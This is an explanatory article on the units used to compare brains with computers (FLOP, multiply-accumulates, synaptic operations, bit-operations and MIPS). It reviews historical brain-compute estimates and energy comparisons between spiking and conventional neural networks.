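# FLOP, multiply-accumulates, synaptic operations and bit-operations: the units used to compare brains with computers

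## What does each unit count?

Scientists have compared the human brain with digital computers since the 1950s, usually by the number of operations each performs per second. People use these figures to estimate how large a computer would have to be to do what a brain does, and some forecasts of artificial intelligence rely on them. Floating-point operations are the most common unit today. Engineers also use multiply-accumulates, synaptic operations and bit-operations, and older estimates use MIPS (millions of instructions per second) or simply "calculations". Because these units count different things, a single neuron can come out at 2,000 in one unit and 10 in another.

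A neuron is a cell that sends and receives electrical and chemical signals. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires, sending a brief pulse called a spike down its output fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike can release chemicals that push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down, and the synaptic weight is the expected size of that push. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. The most thorough study of estimates of the brain's computational power is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It uses about 10^11 neurons, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, which Carlsmith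 calls a "spike through synapse".

### The units

A floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation, with significant digits multiplied by a power of a fixed base. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a rate. For example, classifying a photograph takes some number of FLOP, and a chip can perform at most some number of FLOP/s. The abbreviations are often used inconsistently. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) notes that industry writes FLOPS for the rate, while many computer vision papers write FLOPs or FLOPS for the amount.

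Most of the arithmetic in a neural network goes into weighted sums, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the products. A multiply-accumulate (MAC) is one step of such a sum. *Accuracy is not the only Metric that matters* (2023) defines it as multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, the accumulator. A MAC is one multiplication and one addition, so it usually counts as 2 FLOP. Modern chips perform both in a single fused instruction, but their makers still count it as 2 FLOP on the specification sheet (*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, 2026).

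An accumulate (AC) is a multiply-accumulate (MAC) without the multiplication. It is enough when an input can only be 0 or 1, because the weight is then either added unchanged or not added at all. *NeuroBench* (2023), a benchmark for neuromorphic computing (chips and algorithms modelled on neurons and their spikes), also counts operations with inputs of −1 as ACs, and counts all others as MACs.

Spiking neural networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses over a series of time steps, have their own measure, the synaptic operation (SOP). One SOP is the delivery of one weighted spike to one receiving unit. *SPEAR* (2025), a method for pruning such networks, counts SOPs by multiplying the number of spikes each unit fires by its number of outgoing connections and summing over all units, so a unit that fires three times into 1,000 connections adds 3,000. Some inputs set off more spikes than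 others, so the published figure is an average over a dataset. *NeuroBench* uses the term more broadly. It counts an "effective" synaptic operation whenever a nonzero weight meets a nonzero input, including in MACs, so even a network that never spikes has a score.

None of these counts depends on bit width, or precision, which is the number of bits a computer uses for each number, such as 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4. The prefix FP marks floating-point formats and INT marks integer ones. In principle "FLOP" excludes integer operations, but people use the term more loosely. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models with their training compute in FLOP, but for some older models it enters integer operations instead, according to its *Estimation*.

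A bit-operation count weights each operation by the bit widths of its inputs, most often by their product. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers then counts as 64 bit-operations, and multiplying two 32-bit numbers counts as 1,024. The product suits multiplication because the schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Carlsmith cites an engineering estimate that also grows with the square of the bit width, in which the most efficient digital multiplier erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers. That is 128 bits when n is 4 and 512 when n is 8. The work of addition grows more slowly with bit width, which is one reason other weightings exist.

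### One neuron in every unit

Take a unit with 1,000 inputs, about the low end for a biological neuron if 10^11 neurons share 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

An artificial neuron with 1,000 inputs performs 1,000 multiplications, 999 additions to sum the products, and one more addition for the bias, a constant that shifts the result. The formula in *Measuring what Really Matters* (2021) gives exactly 2,000 FLOP. Halving that gives 1,000 MAC, but the same paper counts 1,001 because it treats the bias as a separate step. The difference is trivial, but it shows that the factor of two between FLOP and MAC is a rule of thumb, not an exact conversion.

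If the unit is instead a spiking neuron and 10 of its 1,000 inputs fire, it adds ten weights to its running total. Ten is the number of spikes expected in ten milliseconds if each input fires once per second. The other 990 connections require no computation, provided that the hardware skips them. The table is based on 8-bit weights, 8-bit inputs for the artificial neuron, and one-bit spikes.

| Unit | Artificial neuron, one pass | Spiking neuron, 10 inputs fire |
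|---|---|---|
| MAC | 1,000 | 0 |
| AC | 0 | 10 |
| FLOP, if the numbers are floating-point | 2,000 | 10 |
| Synaptic operations, "effective" | 1,000 | 10 |
| Synaptic operations, "dense" | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bit-operations, by product | 64,000 | 80 |

The "dense" row follows *NeuroBench*, which also counts operations as though every weight and input were nonzero. This is the number of operations performed by a machine that cannot skip zeros. The spiking neuron needs 800, 200 or 100 times fewer operations than the artificial one, or no fewer, depending on the row.

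The operations in the two columns also don't produce the same result. An artificial neuron outputs a graded number in one pass, while a spiking neuron may need many time steps to convey as much. After 100 steps with 10 spikes each, the spiking neuron has performed 1,000 accumulates, matching the artificial neuron's 1,000 MACs. *NeuroBench* warns that the saving can also disappear when a normalization step, which rescales signals before they reach the weights, turns a few binary spikes into a full set of graded values. The 10 accumulates then become 1,000 MACs, however rarely the units fire. The table also leaves out the computation of whether the neuron fires, which a simulation has to perform.

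### Multiply-accumulates under the label FLOP

Many programmers regard a fused multiply-add as one operation, so machine-learning papers often print MAC counts in a column headed "FLOPs". *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet family of image-recognition networks, makes the unit clear by putting a 34-layer network at "3.6 billion FLOPs (multiply-adds)". *Deep Learning Based Framework for Iranian License Plate Detection and Recognition* (2022) reprints the ResNet table with a row headed only "FLOPs", which lists the 152-layer version at 11.3 billion. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, also use "FLOPs" when they list that network at 11 billion and their own EfficientNet-B1 at 0.70 billion. Desislavov and colleagues noticed this habit and double the figures they take from computer-vision papers, so their tables list ResNet-152 at 22.6 billion FLOP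 and EfficientNet-B1 at 1.40 billion.

One brain estimate appears to count MACs as FLOP. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer study, assumes that EfficientNet-B2 uses 10^9 FLOP to classify an image, assumes ten images a second, and scales the result up to the whole brain. Tan and Le list 1.0 billion for B2 in the same column as B1's 0.70 billion, so the true figure is presumably closer to 2 billion FLOP. The difference matters little there, because his results by this method range from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. It matters more when someone divides a chip's rating by a network's FLOP count. A chip rated at 10^14 FLOP/s seems able to classify 100,000 images a second at a billion FLOP each. If those are MACs, the maximum is 50,000, and real workloads rarely reach the maximum.

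Converting FLOP to MACs sometimes gives a MAC count to layers that perform none. *A reconfigurable smart camera implementation for jet flames characterization* (2026) does this for network layers that only compare numbers, such as max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image. The paper acknowledges that these layers perform no multiply-accumulates, but assigns them a MAC count by halving their FLOP.

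### Events, operations and capacity

Even when the units are correct, a figure such as 10^15 per second may be any of three quantities: the number of synaptic events in a brain, the number of operations a computer would need to imitate them, or the number of operations some machine can perform. Only the third is a computer specification that one could look up. The number of synaptic events is a question for neuroscience, and the number of operations needed to imitate them depends on which model of a neuron one thinks is good enough.

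Authors easily move from one unit to another because the numbers often coincide. Carlsmith quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who in 2017 multiplied about 10^11 neurons by about 10^4 connections each and about one firing per second, and suggested that 10^15 FLOP/s might suffice to simulate a brain. The product is a number of synaptic events per second. It equals the required FLOP/s only if one FLOP is enough to imitate one event, and Carlsmith's range allows up to 100 FLOPs per event.

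Going from operation counts to actual machines also requires an assumption. Carlsmith assumes throughout that memory and communication never slow the arithmetic, and he warns that his estimates therefore don't show which actual computers would be sufficient. He compares the brain with the V100, an Nvidia graphics processor that performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. If each synapse stores roughly one byte, a machine would need 3,000 to 30,000 V100s just to store the brain's synaptic weights, regardless of how much arithmetic it had to do.

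### Enough for the brain, or equivalent to it

Carlsmith looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be *sufficient* for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, given the right software. He declines to name a number *equivalent* to the brain.

He explains the difference with a bridge analogy. Someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river and wonders whether there are enough bricks. The only guide is an old bridge nearby. If it is made of brick, they can count its bricks. If it is made of steel, they can try to work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, and conclude that, say, 100,000 are enough. The true minimum may be far lower, since studying the old bridge doesn't show what the best possible design is. But the question of how many bricks are equivalent to the steel bridge has no definite answer until one specifies what the equivalence is for.

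Carlsmith finds four things that people might mean by it. One is the FLOP/s required to perform the brain's tasks in any way whatever. This is a clear idea, but the number depends on the most efficient algorithm possible, about which the brain gives only indirect evidence. (The researcher Paul Christiano told him that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are probably close to maximally efficient, which would narrow the gap.)

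Others mean the FLOP/s required to perform the tasks in a brain-like way, but it is hard to say how brain-like the method must be. Carlsmith illustrates this with the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, running the game Donkey Kong. It is unclear whether a simulation that plays the game "the way the chip does it" must reproduce every transistor, must reproduce every logic gate, or may use a different adder. Each choice requires a different number of FLOP/s, and none of them is *the* algorithm of the chip. The same problem arises with the brain's neurons, ion channels and proteins.

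Another reading covers only systems that some process could actually find, such as human engineering or a training run. Carlsmith thinks the most useful version for forecasting is the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to match the brain will use. Neuroscience is least informative about this version.

Finally, the phrase may rest on a looser analogy with computers, as when people ask how many operations per second the brain performs. Carlsmith replies that "operation" has no generic meaning, since a brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it delivers spikes to synapses, and an author who counts only one of these must explain why. That explanation turns the question back into one about tasks or brain-likeness.

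Any of these definitions should give the right figure for a machine whose capacity is known, a test Carlsmith credits to Christiano. A V100, for example, should come out at about 10^14 FLOP/s. A definition based on faithfully simulating every transistor fails badly, because the simulation would take far more FLOP/s than the chip performs. One definition that passes is the lowest FLOP/s sufficient for any useful task that an ideally skilled programmer could get the machine to do. This makes good sense for a V100, but to apply it to a brain, one would first have to decide whether programming includes adjusting synapses directly or only teaching and talking.

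The two best-known forecasters in this tradition, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, both wrote about hardware that matches the brain. Carlsmith finds it not entirely clear which concept they meant, though he sees some support for the first concept, matching the brain's task performance by any means.

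## What did early estimates mean by MIPS and calculations per second?

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power in instructions per second, and Kurzweil used "calculations" per second. Other early authors counted bits, nerve impulses or analog additions. Later lists put many of these figures in one column headed FLOPS, although most of the original authors were not counting floating-point arithmetic.

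### Instructions and MIPS

An instruction is a single step that a processor carries out, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers, comparing them or jumping to another part of the program. Many instructions do no arithmetic, so a MIPS figure is not a count of additions and multiplications.

How much one instruction accomplishes depends on the machine. The VAX 11/780, a minicomputer that Digital Equipment introduced in 1977, could add two numbers held in memory and store the sum with a single instruction. A reduced-instruction-set (RISC) processor takes four: two loads, an addition and a store. Instruction counts therefore overstate the work a RISC machine does relative to a VAX.

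To compare machines fairly, people timed them on the same programs. The VAX became the standard for comparison (Compute!, 1992), and a machine as fast as a VAX was rated at 1 MIPS, although the VAX itself executed only about half a million of its own instructions per second. A National Academies report quotes a rating of "20 VAX-equivalent MIPS" for Intel's i486 chip, meaning it ran programs about 20 times as fast as a VAX. Such ratings are easy to get wrong. *Modern Microprocessor MIPS*, on R-bloggers, compared benchmark scores with older ratings and put a 3 GHz dual-core processor at 2,000 to 3,000 MIPS, an order of magnitude below an original guess of 20,000.

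### From MIPS to FLOPS

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom looked for a conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a 2008 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on what it would take to copy a brain in software. They used John McCallum's data on computer price and performance, and took FLOP/s from LINPACK, a benchmark that solves systems of linear equations. The logarithms of MIPS and FLOP/s correlated at 0.79, and FLOP/s grew as MIPS to the power 0.89, so a machine with ten times the MIPS had about eight times the FLOP/s.

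For forecasting they chose a more cautious exponent of 0.8. Their formula has P dollars buying 2.3 × P^0.8 million FLOP/s in 2007, when a dollar bought about 1 MIPS. Together these amount to a conversion rule:

MFLOPS ≈ 2.3 × MIPS^0.8

The rule converts Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS to about 6×10^12 FLOP/s if a single computer supplies all of it. If 100 million separate computers supply 1 MIPS each, the rule gives 2.3 million FLOP/s per computer, or 2.3×10^14 FLOP/s in all, which is 40 times more for the same total MIPS. Any rule with an exponent below one gives a result that depends on how the hardware is divided.

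The data don't support much precision. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the constant in front varied between computers by at least two orders of magnitude, and that expensive machines delivered fewer FLOP/s per MIPS than cheap ones. They also wondered whether the low exponent came from early computers, which needed one or more instructions for each numerical operation, while later processors could finish several operations per clock cycle. When they fitted each five-year period between 1970 and 2000 separately, the more reliable exponents were all close to 1.

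### Moravec's instructions

In the early 1970s, Moravec first compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits, which gave about 10^12 operations per second. His better-known method starts from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A million optic nerve fibres carry its output, and each signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina took 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

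Moravec then scaled his retina estimate up to the whole brain. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he noted that the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. He took 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at 10^13 instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he used volume alone and reached 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. Both estimates used the same unit and retina figure, so the tenfold increase came entirely from the scale factor.

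In *Power and Presence*, an online summary of a chapter from his 1998 book, Moravec (1998) explained that he rated each animal or machine by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. His MIPS figures therefore do not count instructions that a brain executes. His definition supports the reading Carlsmith leaned towards, that the figure concerns matching the brain's performance by any means.

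Moravec applied the same rule to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips, and an ordinary chess program needed about 16,000 instructions per position. That gives a rating of about 3 million MIPS, although Deep Blue's general-purpose processors ran at only about 1,000 MIPS. The rating depends as much on the ordinary program as on Deep Blue. An equally good program that needed 1,600 instructions per position would have lowered Deep Blue's rating tenfold with no change to the machine. The brain's rating depends in the same way on the figure of 100 instructions per edge detection.

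Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second comes to 1,000 per second for each of 10^11 neurons. He said this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons at once.

Later versions of Moravec's estimate used different units. Moravec wrote "calculations" in *ripples and puddles* (2000). Adams (2013), in *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?*, assumed that each retinal image takes 10^8 floating-point operations, where Moravec had 10^8 instructions, and so arrived at 10^14 FLOP/s. Converting at one FLOP per instruction gives a figure 17 times higher than Sandberg and Bostrom's rule for a single machine.

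Moravec's estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain changed more than his forecast dates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that in 1974 he thought a project on the scale of Apollo could reach 10^12 operations per second in about ten years. In 1989 he put the requirement at 10^13 and expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty, around 2030. By 1998 his estimate was ten times higher, but he still expected home computers to reach it before 2030, because computing power for a given price was by then doubling every year instead of every 18 months or two years.

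### Counting synapses

The cryptographer Ralph Merkle was unusually careful about units. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), he wrote that neither MIPS nor megaflops seemed to suit a brain, and he made three estimates in three other units.

In the simplest of them, he multiplied 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second.

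Another estimate came from energy. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, called nodes of Ranvier, and an impulse jumps from one gap to the next. Merkle treated each node and the stretch of fibre after it as a capacitor of 9×10^-13 farads that discharges and recharges by 0.11 volts. The energy per jump is half the capacitance times the voltage squared, about 5×10^-15 joules. He allowed the brain 10 watts for computing, which is enough for at most 2×10^15 jumps per second. He then converted jumps to synapse operations. A person recognizes an image in about 100 milliseconds, and he reasoned that in that time a signal crosses at most 100 synapses and travels about 100 millimetres. That gives one synapse per millimetre, and so one jump per synapse operation.

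For the remaining estimate, Merkle scaled up from the retina, as Moravec had, but counted "analog adds". He assumed 100 additions per output, 100 outputs per second and a brain 100 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 10^12 to 10^14 per second. He was not surprised that this estimate was the lowest, because he thought an analog addition was a more powerful operation than the passage of one impulse. He then combined his three estimates, each in a different unit, into a single range of 10^13 to 10^16 "operations per second", and compared the brain with an IBM supercomputer rated at 10^12 floating-point operations per second.

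The chip designer Carver Mead, in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), used the same inputs as Merkle's synapse count, 10^15 synapses and ten pulses a second, and called the result 10^16 "complex operations" a second.

Kurzweil's calculations are also events at synapses. His essay *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, from about 1992, equates 2×10^16 calculations per second with neuron connections per second. The same figure appears in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), as the product of 10^11 neurons, 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used a similar product, rounded to 10^16, and took the rate from a neuron's reset time of five milliseconds. A neuron with that reset time can fire at most 200 times a second, so Kurzweil's figure describes a brain in which every neuron fires at its limit. (For a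 more detailed simulation he allowed 1,000 calculations per spike, which raises the total to 10^19.)

Kurzweil's early date is based on hardware built for neural networks. He assumed that the number and speed of its parallel units would both double every 18 months, so that it could process four times as many connections per second. This gives a thousandfold gain every seven and a half years. On that basis he expected a personal neural computer to match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019. Both later books give about 2020 as the date for a $1,000 computer with the brain's capacity.

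All of these authors counted work only when an impulse arrives. *UPLOAD* (Leitl, 1997), a message to an online discussion of brain simulation, instead counts 100 ordinary computer operations per synapse per millisecond. With 10^15 synapses, the same number Merkle used, this gives 10^20 operations per second, 10,000 times Merkle's count. Updating each synapse 1,000 times a second instead of 10 accounts for one factor of 100, and counting 100 operations per update instead of one accounts for the other.

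### Spikes as bits

Some authors estimated information rather than computation. In *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), the mathematician John von Neumann assumed that each nerve cell receives about 14 bits of input per second, or 1.4×10^11 bits per second for 10^10 cells. He multiplied this by a lifetime of about 2×10^9 seconds to estimate how much a brain could store if it forgot nothing. He did not mean the bit rate as a rate of computation.

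In *The Future of Computers* (Freitas, 1996), an article in the magazine *Analog*, the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas measured the brain's computing speed in bits per second. He assumed 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing ten times a second, and counted each of the resulting 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses per second as one bit. His later book, *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999), also counts one bit per spike, so nerve cells that fire 5 to 100 times a second process 5 to 100 bits per second.

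If we assume that each floating-point operation handles one 64-bit word, Freitas's 10^14 bits per second convert to 10^14 / 64 ≈ 1.6×10^12 FLOP/s.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the product, 2.5×10^17 bits per second, to 10^17 operations per second, counting each bit as one operation, whereas Freitas counted 64 bits as one operation.

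The two estimates also start from different numbers of spikes. The table applies each convention to each author's spikes, which separates the two effects.

| Convention | Freitas's 10^14 spikes/s | Bostrom's 5×10^16 spikes/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per spike, 64 bits per operation | 1.6×10^12 | 7.8×10^14 |
| 5 bits per spike, 1 bit per operation | 5×10^14 | 2.5×10^17 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 160,000. The choice of unit accounts for a factor of 5 × 64 = 320, which is nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 500 is a difference in the number of spikes, because Bostrom assumed ten times the neurons, five times the synapses per neuron and ten times the firing rate.

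A computer would need one accumulate to process a spike, however many bits of information the spike carries. Under Bostrom's method, a spike instead counts as five operations, and under the 64-bit convention it counts as 1/64 of a FLOP, as if one FLOP could process 64 spikes. At one accumulate per spike, the totals would be 10^14 and 5×10^16 accumulates per second.

Bostrom used his figure as an upper bound and Moravec's 10^14 as the lower one. Starting from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5×10^12 operations per second, he calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008. They would reach the upper bound in about 2015 if speeds doubled every 12 months, or 2024 if they doubled every 18. A factor of 320 is a little over eight doublings, so the choice of convention alone shifts the projected date by 8 to 12 years. If Freitas's estimate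 is read as one teraflop, the fastest supercomputer of 1997 had already about matched the brain.

### One column of FLOPS

Sandberg and Bostrom collected most of these estimates in a table and converted the units to FLOPS and bits "whenever possible". They converted Kurzweil's calculations per second to FLOPS but left Moravec's figure in MIPS and Freitas's in bits per second. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a web page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, reproduces the table and gives the range of published estimates as 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS. AI Impacts cautions that it has not reviewed the estimates and that some don't look credible.

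Both ends of that range are counts of something other than FLOP. The high end, 10^28, comes from an estimate that treats the proteins in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, as bits that switch every nanosecond. The low end, 10^12, is the lowest of Merkle's figures for analog additions.

Two other entries in the table each leave out a factor. One gives the brain 2×10^12 synaptic operations per second, assuming 50 to 200 billion neurons with 20,000 synapses each, firing 40 times a second. But 2×10^12 is 50 billion times 40, which is the number of neuron firings per second. Including the synapses would give 4×10^16.

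Another entry covers a simulation that divides each neuron into 10,000 compartments and solves the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a standard model of the currents through a neuron's membrane, in each one. At 1,200 FLOP per compartment, the total is 1.2×10^18, which the table gives in FLOPS. But 1,200 FLOP covers only one millisecond of simulated time, so the table reports an amount of work as a rate, and its figure is a thousand times too low. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, correctly gives 1.2 million FLOP per compartment per second, which makes the total 1.2×10^21 FLOP/s.

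Sandberg acknowledged in the same paper that one processor operation may not correspond to one floating-point operation, but thought this might not matter for order-of-magnitude estimates. The examples above suggest that it does matter, because the errors and differences in convention amount to two or three orders of magnitude or more.

### The estimates taken apart

Among the estimates in the table below that count synapses, the number of synapses varies by a factor of 100, and the rate per synapse varies by a factor of 20 if we exclude Leitl's fixed time steps. The number of operations counted per spike varies by a factor of 320, from 1/64 to 5, even without Kurzweil's more detailed simulation. The convention for converting spikes to operations therefore caused more of the spread than either biological quantity.

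The table's estimates of impulses at synapses are all too high as well, because they assume that neurons fire too often, and comparing them with one another doesn't reveal this shared error. Carlsmith's average is 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and Sandberg reports that neurons firing more than 3.1 times a second on average would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Every firing rate in these estimates is at least three times that limit.

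| Estimate | Synapses, or what stands in for them | Rate per second | What counts as one unit | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann 1958 | 10^10 nerve cells | none | 1 bit of input, 14 per cell per second | 1.4×10^11 bits |
| Moravec 1989 | 10^6 retinal outputs × 10^4 | 10 | 1 instruction, 100 per output | 10^13 instructions |
| Moravec 1998 | 10^6 retinal outputs × 10^5 | 10 | 1 instruction, 100 per output | 10^14 instructions |
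| Merkle 1989, by counting | 10^15 | 10 | 1 impulse at a synapse | 10^16 synapse operations |
| Merkle 1989, by energy | 10 watts | none | 1 jump of a millimetre, 5×10^-15 joules | 2×10^15 jumps |
| Merkle 1989, by retina | 10^6 retinal outputs × 10^2 to 10^4 | 100 | 1 analog addition, 100 per output | 10^12 to 10^14 additions |
| Mead 1990 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 pulse at a synapse | 10^16 "complex operations" |
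| Freitas 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1 bit per spike, 64 bits per FLOP | 10^14 bits, or 1.6×10^12 FLOP |
| Leitl 1997 | 10^15 | 1,000 time steps | 1 computer operation, 100 per step | 10^20 operations |
| Bostrom 1998 | 5×10^14 | 100 | 1 bit, 5 per spike | 2.5×10^17 "ops", rounded to 10^17 |
| Kurzweil 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation per connection | 2×10^16 calculations |
| Kurzweil 2005 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation per spike, or 1,000 | 10^16 or 10^19 calculations |

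## How much cheaper is an accumulate than a multiply-accumulate?

Researchers who build spiking networks usually estimate that an accumulate takes about a fifth of the energy of a MAC. That ratio holds for 32-bit floating-point numbers when the energy used by memory access is ignored. The accumulate's advantage shrinks, and can even reverse, when either condition changes.

### The standard formula

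For an ordinary network, researchers count the MACs in one pass and charge 4.6 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) for each. For a spiking network with the same connections, they charge 0.9 pJ for each accumulate:

E(ordinary) = 4.6 pJ × MACs

E(spiking) = 0.9 pJ × MACs × T × r

Here T is the number of time steps and r is the firing rate, which in this literature means the fraction of units that fire in an average step. Neuroscientists use the term to mean spikes per second. T × r is the number of spikes an average connection carries while the network processes one input. The two energies are equal when T × r is 4.6 / 0.9 ≈ 5.1, so by the standard formula a spiking network saves energy if the average connection carries fewer than about five spikes per input.

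*The Dormant Spiking Neuron* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical result. It lists an ordinary ResNet-18, classifying small images, at 0.56 billion operations and 2.55 millijoules. That is about 4.6 pJ per operation, so the operations are MACs, although the column is headed FLOPs. A spiking version that runs for four time steps performs 0.30 billion synaptic operations and uses 0.28 millijoules, about one-ninth of the energy. Doing fewer operations accounts for a factor of only 1.9, and the rest of the saving comes from using less energy per operation.

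The energy figures come from Mark Horowitz's *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014). On a 45-nanometre chip process, which dates from about 2008, adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 0.9 pJ and multiplying them takes 3.7 pJ, so a MAC takes 4.6 pJ.

Researchers still use these energy figures. In *SpikeAD*, Song and Stratigopoulos (2026) apply them to a spiking network that finds small objects in drone images, and call this the standard methodology for spiking networks. They use 32-bit floating point to make their results comparable with earlier papers, and state that their energy model leaves out memory, data movement and control.

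### An 8-bit multiply-accumulate

Ordinary networks can also run on 8-bit integers, and integer arithmetic takes much less energy. In Horowitz's table an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2 pJ and a 32-bit integer addition takes 0.1 pJ, so an 8-bit MAC that adds its product to a 32-bit total takes 0.3 pJ, a third of what a 32-bit floating-point accumulate takes. A spiking network that adds floating-point weights therefore uses less energy than an 8-bit network only if each connection carries fewer than 0.33 spikes per input, compared with 5.1 in the standard formula.

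The comparison is fairer if the spiking network uses integers too. Its accumulates then use 0.1 pJ each, and the break-even point is three spikes per connection. Song and Stratigopoulos make this comparison for their largest model. With the 32-bit floating-point energy figures, it uses 18.9 times less energy than the same design with MACs in place of accumulates. With 8-bit weights and integer arithmetic on both sides, it uses 11.1 times less.

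The choice of comparison network matters even more here than the energy assumed per operation. A MAC version of the spiking network would perform about 143 billion MACs per image. EDNet-M, a conventional detector, needs only 44 billion and is slightly more accurate (47.1% against 46.2% on the benchmark's main score), so nobody would choose to run the MAC version. Using energy figures for integer operations, the spiking network uses 3.4 times less energy than EDNet-M. That saving is substantial, but it is less than a fifth of the headline figure, and the estimate still leaves out the energy used by memory.

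### Memory

To add a weight to a running total, a processor has to fetch both from memory, add them and store the new total. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs* (Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok, 2026) includes these memory accesses in a simplified set of energy figures based on Horowitz. In these figures, a multiplication uses 4 times as much energy as a 32-bit addition, and each memory access uses 5 times as much.

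A MAC needs four accesses, to read the input, the weight and the running total and to write the total back. At 5 units per access, plus 4 for the multiplication and 1 for the addition, it uses 25 units. An accumulate has no multi-bit input to read, so its three accesses and one addition use 16 units. A MAC therefore uses about 1.6 times as much as an accumulate, compared with 5 times for the arithmetic alone.

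Sun, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *SpikeQ*, break down the energy of a synaptic operation. They keep the 0.9 pJ for a 32-bit addition, but add 0.0985 pJ for each bit of the weight that the chip reads and 0.18 pJ for transmitting the spike. With a 32-bit weight, the total is about 4.2 pJ, of which the addition is only about 21%. That total is close to what the standard formula assigns to an entire MAC. If we add the energy of the same weight read to both of Horowitz's figures, a MAC uses 7.75 pJ and an accumulate 4.05 pJ, a ratio of 1.9.

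| What the comparison includes | MAC | Accumulate | Ratio, or break-even spikes per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, both in 32-bit floating point | 4.6 pJ | 0.9 pJ | 5.1 |
| Arithmetic, 8-bit integer MAC, 32-bit floating-point accumulate | 0.3 pJ | 0.9 pJ | 0.33 |
| Arithmetic, 8-bit integer MAC, 32-bit integer accumulate | 0.3 pJ | 0.1 pJ | 3 |
| Arithmetic and memory, Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 25 units | 16 units | 1.6 |
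| Floating-point arithmetic and weight reads, at the price of Sun and colleagues | 7.75 pJ | 4.05 pJ | 1.9 |

The last two rows are for an ordinary network that does not skip zeros. If it skips them, it performs fewer MACs, and the break-even point falls in proportion.

The energy used to access memory varies even more than the energy of an accumulate, because a small memory next to the arithmetic unit uses far less than a large one further away. Sun and colleagues put reading a weight at 0.0985 pJ per bit. In *STEP*, a benchmark for spiking transformers, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a figure of 3.12 pJ per bit for a 16-megabyte cache, which is 32 times as much. At that rate, reading one 32-bit number takes about 100 pJ, the same as 22 floating-point MACs.

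### Time steps and bits

A quantized network, which is an ordinary network that runs on few bits, is also the natural comparison for a spiking network because the two can compute the same thing. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) pairs a spiking network of T time steps with a quantized network whose activations have log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up.

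The pairing works because a simple spiking neuron rounds a weighted sum. Suppose that the neuron adds up its weighted input over T steps without any leakage, and that each time it fires it subtracts the threshold θ from its total. If input j sends k_j spikes through a weight w_j, the neuron receives Σ w_j k_j altogether. Each of its n output spikes removes θ. As long as the net input in every step is at least zero and less than θ, the amount left at the end also lies between zero and θ. The number of output spikes is therefore

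n = ⌊ Σ w_j k_j / θ ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A quantized network can calculate the same n in one pass, by multiplying each weight by the number k_j and rounding the sum. Since n can be any whole number from 0 to T, it has T + 1 possible values. With seven steps there are eight values, which fit into three bits.

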